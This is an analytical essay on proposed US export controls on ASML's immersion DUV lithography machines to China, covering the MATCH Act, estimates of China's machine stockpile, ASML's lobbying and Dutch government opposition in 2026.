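In autumn 2026 the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS) proposed banning all exports of immersion DUV machines to China. The Epoch Times' Taiwanese edition dates the CTS report to late September and attributes it to former US export-control officials. The technology press began covering the report in early October, starting with Shilov (2026), *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*.

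CTS's main evidence is a count of immersion machines in China. According to WinFuture's summary, Chinese chipmakers had about 343 at the start of 2026, counting deliveries since 2012. These included 270 NXT:1980i models, 22 NXT:2050i and six NXT:2000i. CTS estimates that China bought 90 of the NXT:1980i in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than €11.6 billion in total. If so, two-thirds of China's machines of that model arrived in those two years. CTS fears that factories will use machines bought for ordinary chips to make advanced ones, so it also wants limits on servicing and spare parts for advanced factories.

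Nobody can check the purchase estimates against ASML's published accounts, as WinFuture points out, and it is unclear how many of the machines are running. But the estimates are plausible. Eighty-nine machines would be 68% of ASML's immersion shipments in 2025, close to the 70% that CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gave as China's share for 2024. The estimates are also awkward for the Dutch government, which has to license each of these sales. If the one for 2025 is right, the government was approving more than one sale a week.

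Zhang reports that Dassen predicted on a call with reporters on 14 October that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese rivals. This was ASML's closest public reply to CTS's report, though Dassen was talking about the bill. Fouquet said on an earnings call that Chinese demand for chipmaking equipment remained strong and that new factories would support it in 2027 and beyond.

Dassen was talking about the machines that China might make later, so his reply doesn't really address CTS's worry about the chips that China can make on ASML's machines now. Fouquet's remark slightly supports CTS's argument, since strong demand for foreign equipment suggests that Chinese substitutes are not yet good or plentiful enough.

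### Does the loss outweigh the delay?

The lack of EUV raises China's costs and lowers its yields, but it hasn't stopped Chinese chipmaking. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes Huawei as close to producing millions of advanced AI chips on older machines. Its analysts see this as a reason to close the gap in the controls, but it is equally a reason to doubt how much the EUV ban has delayed China.

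A complete ban would probably hurt China before its own substitutes were ready. CTS estimates that China would lose about 90 machines a year, and Aishengna plans to make 20 in 2027. The length of the shortage would depend on how much the ban sped up domestic production. Suppose domestic output starts at 20 machines a year and grows by 10 a year without a ban and by 20 with one. These growth figures are invented. Suppose also that all machines are equally good and that China wants every one it can get. Under the ban, China's yearly supply would match the no-ban level in the tenth year, and its total stock of new machines would do so in the nineteenth. If output under the ban grew by 40 a year instead, yearly supply would catch up in the fourth year. Dassen's argument depends on something like the faster case, but ASML has published no estimate of how much a ban would speed up Chinese production.

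A ban on servicing could have a quicker effect, because it would reach machines that China already owns. Kotasthane argues that it matters more than the ban on sales. China's stockpile would lessen the effect. In July 2024 ASML's chief executive was already saying that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" the equipment and spare parts they had bought, according to Allen.

In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), an anonymous writer who claims 30 years in the field, makes the most detailed argument against a servicing ban. The writer argues that if ASML left, Aishengna would be free to maintain about 350 immersion machines and take them apart. Aishengna would also gain access to the operating data that ASML uses to improve its designs and that even the factories running the machines can't see. Continued sales would keep Chinese rivals out of the market, the writer argues, just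 as ASML's presence keeps Nikon's comparable immersion machines out of advanced factories.

This supports ASML's conclusion but not its sense of urgency, because @lithos_graphein thinks that China is a long way from building such machines and that time favours Washington. The Nikon example also applies less well to China, where the state can press chipmakers to buy domestic equipment. According to Allen, Chinese firms already reverse-engineer the Western tools they buy, so selling them more machines carries a risk too. The point about operating data is stronger, because owning a machine doesn't provide that data.

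ASML may lose less from export controls than its Chinese sales suggest. In July 2024 Dassen told investors that ASML forecasts demand from the world's need for wafers, and that it doesn't matter which country makes them. If so, some of the machines that China couldn't buy would go to factories elsewhere. That is less likely for machines that make older kinds of chips, because manufacturers outside China are wary of expanding into a market that Chinese factories may flood.

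Allen and Fouquet disagree about whether further controls would add much to China's motivation. Allen thinks it was nearly at its maximum by 2022 and that no change in Western policy would persuade Beijing to give up, so each new restriction takes something away from China and adds little to its effort. Fouquet thinks a DUV cutoff would still add a lot. His view is plausible for chipmakers, which could buy 89 NXT:1980i machines in 2025 and had little commercial reason to risk using an untested machine. Allen's view is more convincing for the Chinese state, which was paying for domestic lithography long before the controls began.

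### What evidence would settle it?

Nobody can observe how China's lithography would have developed without export controls after 2018. The nearest available comparison is between kinds of machine that governments have restricted to different degrees. China's dry DUV machines, the least restricted kind, are in production. Its immersion DUV machines, which are more restricted, are in validation, and its EUV machine, the most restricted, is a prototype. If being refused a machine were the main driver of progress, China should have got furthest with EUV. The more restricted machines are also harder to build, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the controls. It does suggest that being refused a machine doesn't spur enough progress to offset the difficulty of building it.

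ASML's argument would be stronger if SMIC or another chipmaker placed repeat orders with Aishengna after validation and said it did so because it risked losing ASML's machines or servicing. Chinese budget records showing a jump in lithography funding soon after a particular restriction would be even stronger evidence. If Congress passes a ban, the most direct test of Dassen's prediction will be how much Aishengna's output grows in the following years.

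The case for controls would look stronger if Aishengna's machines stayed in validation for years, or if factories used them only for undemanding layers. It would also look stronger if there were evidence that missing foreign parts had delayed the machines, or if China made fewer AI chips after its imports of immersion machines dropped. Twenty working machines in 2027 would be an achievement for Aishengna, but they wouldn't show that the controls had caused it, since Beijing had wanted such machines by 2025 anyway.

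## How has ASML pressed its case in Washington and The Hague?

On 3 April 2026, the day after US lawmakers announced the MATCH Act, Sterling reported that the bill would extend the limits on ASML's immersion DUV sales to China and stop the company from selling to or servicing China's leading chipmakers. Sterling noted that presidents had led the earlier rounds of controls, but this one came from Congress. The Dutch foreign ministry said it was "not our place to comment on draft legislation" from another country. By December the Dutch prime minister was calling the bill unacceptable, and ASML's finance chief had said publicly that it would backfire.

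### What the bill would do

The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) covers every immersion DUV machine, however precisely it aligns. It would therefore treat the NXT:1970i and 1980i, which ASML can still sell to China, the same as newer models. A wider ban would apply to factories that make advanced chips or belong to SMIC, Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong, the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC, or a Chinese toolmaker. These factories could not buy or service any equipment subject to US export rules, so ASML would also lose its dry DUV sales to them.

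ASML also sells older DUV machines to South Korean and Taiwanese companies with factories in China. The bill would let those companies keep equipping their existing factories there, as long as the factories stay in foreign hands, but not new ones. Sterling wrote that the new law would prohibit these sales, which goes further than the bill's text.

Most of the bill's pressure falls on allied governments. Washington would first ask the Netherlands and Japan to adopt the same controls. After 150 days, US officials would have to certify to Congress that every ally had done so, or list those that had not and impose American controls on exports from those countries. They could claim authority over any machine with any American content, where the threshold in 2018 was 25%. They could also claim authority over any machine containing chips made with American technology, which probably covers every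 machine. Washington could also restrict what ASML does with American components. This would work without any claim over the finished machine, because ASML's DUV light sources come from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego.

Michael Baumgartner, the Republican congressman who introduced the bill, softened it before the committee vote. The new version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), dates from 20 April.

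| | 2 April text | 20 April text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to adopt the controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licences to export immersion machines to Chinese-owned factories | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at the restricted factories | Licence needed, policy of denial | Licence needed, no clear policy |
| Chipmakers singled out by name or by reference to an earlier law | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |

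Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse by default but can make exceptions. The servicing clause requires a licence but does not require officials to refuse one. However, a later clause has them certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", which could mean the standard for exports. The new text also replaces the explicit reference to immersion machines with a reference to a category in the US control list. Freifeld, who had seen a scaled-back draft by 16 April, reported that it kept the countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion machines.

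The existing Dutch licence requirement would not satisfy the bill, because The Hague has been granting licences for the older models. To comply, The Hague would have to start refusing them. If it later relaxed its licensing, Washington would have to reimpose American controls within 60 days of finding out. The US would also write to the heads of allied toolmakers, presumably including Fouquet, to explain their obligations and the penalties.

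### The sponsors' case

Sterling wrote that the bill is meant to protect the US lead in AI by denying China tools it cannot make, and to hold companies in allied countries to the same rules as their American rivals.

Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, put the first aim most strongly. "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips," he said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). That overstates what a sales ban could do, since Chinese chipmakers already own several hundred immersion machines. His claim would be closer to the truth if the US also blocked servicing, but Baumgartner's revision made that provision less certain.

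John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, promised "a level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers", according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership*. This argument is stronger for etching and deposition tools, where American firms compete with Japan's Tokyo Electron, than for lithography, where ASML has no American rival that loses orders when it sells to China.

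Moolenaar also told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market, according to the Dutch technology site IO+ (*ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). ASML's leaders predict the same outcome, but they think refusing to sell to China brings it closer.

### Progress in Congress

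The House committee advanced H.R. 8170 on 22 April. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), lists 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors and no later action on the bill. The Senate companion, S. 4281, is also bipartisan. Pete Ricketts introduced it on 13 April with Andy Kim, James Risch and Chuck Schumer, and it went to the Senate banking committee, according to the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

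Supporters then looked to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress almost always passes. The House approved its version on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). By late November the Dutch cabinet regarded the MATCH Act as tied to the defence legislation and was trying to separate the two, because it saw no chance that Congress would reject the whole package.

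Support had also grown. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes this to reports about Nvidia and suspected Chinese espionage, which had little to do with lithography.

The bill's prospects looked less certain on 8 December, when Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said it was too broad and might not make it into the defence act if lawmakers couldn't amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Gallego still expected enough support to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

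If Congress passed it at the end of December, the allies' deadline would depend on the version. The 240-day version would give them until late August 2027, or late October with the extension. The original 150 days, which Stanciuc was still quoting in November, would give them until the end of May.

### What ASML stands to lose

China accounted for 33% of ASML's sales in 2025, and in January the company expected that share to fall to about 20% in 2026. The share is shrinking largely because ASML is selling much more elsewhere, and Chinese revenue in euros should fall much less. The Dutch broadcaster NOS put that revenue at €27 billion over three years, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). That averages €9 billion a year, about what Sterling expected for 2026 in the July analysis of Aishengna.

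The €9 billion figure is a little uncertain. *Chip toolmaker ASML expected to shine light on capacity and China challenges*, by Sterling and Vifflin, reports that before its July results ASML was forecasting total revenue of €36 billion to €40 billion for the year. A fifth of that is €7 billion to €8 billion, so €9 billion would imply total sales of about €45 billion. IO+ gives the amount at risk as up to $9 billion, which was just under €8 billion at July's exchange rate.

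The bill would not necessarily end all of ASML's business in China. Foreign-owned factories there could keep buying, and so could Chinese factories outside the restricted group, as long as they bought dry machines. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that NXT:1980i purchases came to €11.6 billion in 2024 and 2025, which suggests that immersion machines alone bring in nearly €6 billion a year. Servicing in China is worth another $1 billion to $1.5 billion, according to figures IO+ describes as the usual ones.

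ASML might also face penalties in China. Chinese decrees adopted in 2026 threaten foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, IO+ reports. If ASML obeyed Washington by no longer servicing a machine under contract, it could break Chinese law.

In October, Rochefort (2026) reported on the French technology site Clubic that ASML's sales in China had risen 109% in a single quarter (*Les ventes d’ASML en Chine bondissent de 109 %*). Without the euro amounts, the percentage is little guide to the year's sales. If, to use invented figures, sales rose from €1.1 billion to €2.3 billion, that would be a 109% jump, but €2.3 billion is only about a quarter of the €9 billion expected for 2026. ASML still expected China to provide about 20% of annual sales when it published those results, so the rise may largely reflect the timing of deliveries. Some customers may also have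 been buying ahead of a ban. Baumgartner's text addresses this possibility by requiring officials who want to extend the deadline to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

Roger Dassen, the finance chief, was relaxed about the bill in April, telling shareholders on the day the House committee advanced it that it was too early to guess the outcome (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026, *ASML Determined Not to Become Chip Industry Bottleneck*). He said that if governments limited sales to one part of the world, the need for chip capacity would remain and "someone else has to raise their hand".

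In April Dassen reassured investors about demand for ASML's machines. That is compatible with his October warning that the bill would speed up Chinese rivals, but it weakens any claim that the bill would badly hurt ASML soon. If factories elsewhere bought the machines China couldn't, the company's main worry would be a stronger Chinese rival years later. That worry was easier to explain to reporters by October, because the news about Aishengna had come out in July.

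### ASML in Washington

ASML declined to comment on the bill to Sterling on 3 April and to Freifeld on 16 April. On 17 April its American subsidiary signed a disclosure showing that it had lobbied on the bill.

ASML US's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists H.R. 8170 under trade, manufacturing and science. It also lists both houses of Congress and many executive bodies, including the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and the Treasury and the White House science office. ASML US used four lobbyists, one of them a former senior House staffer. They also lobbied on the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, and on tax relief between the US and Taiwan.

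A report signed in mid-April normally covers January to March, but Baumgartner introduced the bill on 2 April, so ASML's lobbyists may have been discussing a draft before the public saw it. Companies don't have to disclose on these forms what they asked for. They also report only one spending total for the quarter, so it's impossible to tell from the total how much effort went into lobbying on the MATCH Act.

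The changes between 2 and 20 April gave ASML more time and made it less certain that servicing would end. ASML may have contributed to these changes, but other toolmakers and allied governments also had reasons to want them. The draft that Freifeld saw kept the restriction on immersion machines, which would cost ASML most, so if ASML was pressing for its removal, that effort failed.

ASML's leaders have also dealt with the administration directly, and not always on friendly terms. In a series of meetings in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senior ASML executives he was concerned about an EUV machine in China. Press accounts don't name the executives, so it's unclear whether Fouquet attended. The lobbying form doesn't show this either, because it covers the work of registered lobbyists, not a chief executive's visits.

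ASML told Reuters that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or "any component, module or equipment specially designed to be used in an EUV machine", according to *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, by Shah, Dey and Peverieri. The company also argued that a 180-tonne machine that needs constant servicing could hardly be moved or run without its knowledge.

Nobody has published evidence for the allegation. Gore-Langton reports that the Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof. Senior officials said anonymously that they had signs of bad faith, including exports of EUV-related equipment, but they called the evidence too sensitive to share. ASML's denial covers only its own shipments, so a machine or parts could still have reached China through someone else. Practical obstacles make it unlikely that a complete working machine did. Parts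 are more plausible, especially since Reuters reports that former ASML engineers built China's EUV prototype, but no official has publicly linked the prototype to Lutnick's claim.

### The Dutch government

The foreign ministry initially said little, but by late June members of the Dutch cabinet had gone to Washington twice over the bill. On the second visit, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, said that export control works best "when countries cooperate out of conviction", NL Times reported. He objected to the idea that the US could impose measures on the Netherlands, and said that questions about the core of the Dutch economy were "for us to decide".

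Sjoerdsma objects to who makes the rules. He pointed out that the Netherlands already works with the US to keep technology out of the wrong hands, and he did not argue that China should be free to buy the machines. According to Stanciuc, his ministry told POLITICO in November that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners".

Prime Minister Rob Jetten said in New York on 24 September that he was confident of finding a solution with the Trump administration, according to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten rekent op oplossing voor dreigende restricties ASML* (2026). But the bill came from Congress, and the White House could not easily stop it because it was linked to the defence act. On 27 November Jetten called the bill "disproportionate" and "unacceptable" and said he would raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ASML bespreken met Trump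 op G20 in Miami* (2026) also quotes his argument that ASML's machines are among the few technologies for which both the Americans and the Chinese depend on Europe.

Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, quoted Jetten in French as calling the bill "extremely imprudent" in Paris on 2 December (*Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions*, 2026). Two days later, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported a direct appeal to Congress. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December.

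The European Union has given the Dutch clear support. Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that he would keep trying to persuade Washington together with the EU, and four days later Maroš Šefčovič, the European trade commissioner, said that allies should consult each other to agree on export controls. The public evidence of help from individual governments is weaker. Jetten spoke in Paris just before he and President Emmanuel Macron chaired a technology summit, but Xinhua reports no French promise on the bill. Germany has a commercial interest, since Zeiss supplies ASML's optics and Trumpf its lasers, but that doesn't show what the German government has done.

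ASML's dealings with The Hague are harder to trace than its lobbying in Washington. Dutch ministers publish their appointments, but the entries rarely show what visitors asked for. Wennink said after leaving office that he had lobbied against overly tight restrictions, but he didn't give a full account of whom he met or what changed as a result. The Dutch statements on the MATCH Act cover only what ministers told Washington and parliament.

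Dutch ministers had enough reason to oppose the bill without prompting from ASML, because it threatens the country's most valuable company and would give another government power over Dutch exports. Their opposition hardened as the bill's chances improved, as one would expect with or without lobbying. The Dutch government has also acted against ASML's commercial interests in earlier licensing decisions.

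ASML and the Dutch government also want slightly different things. If The Hague adopted the MATCH Act's controls as its own policy, it would keep formal authority over Dutch exports and avoid the American measures that Sjoerdsma objects to, but ASML would lose the same sales as under the Act.
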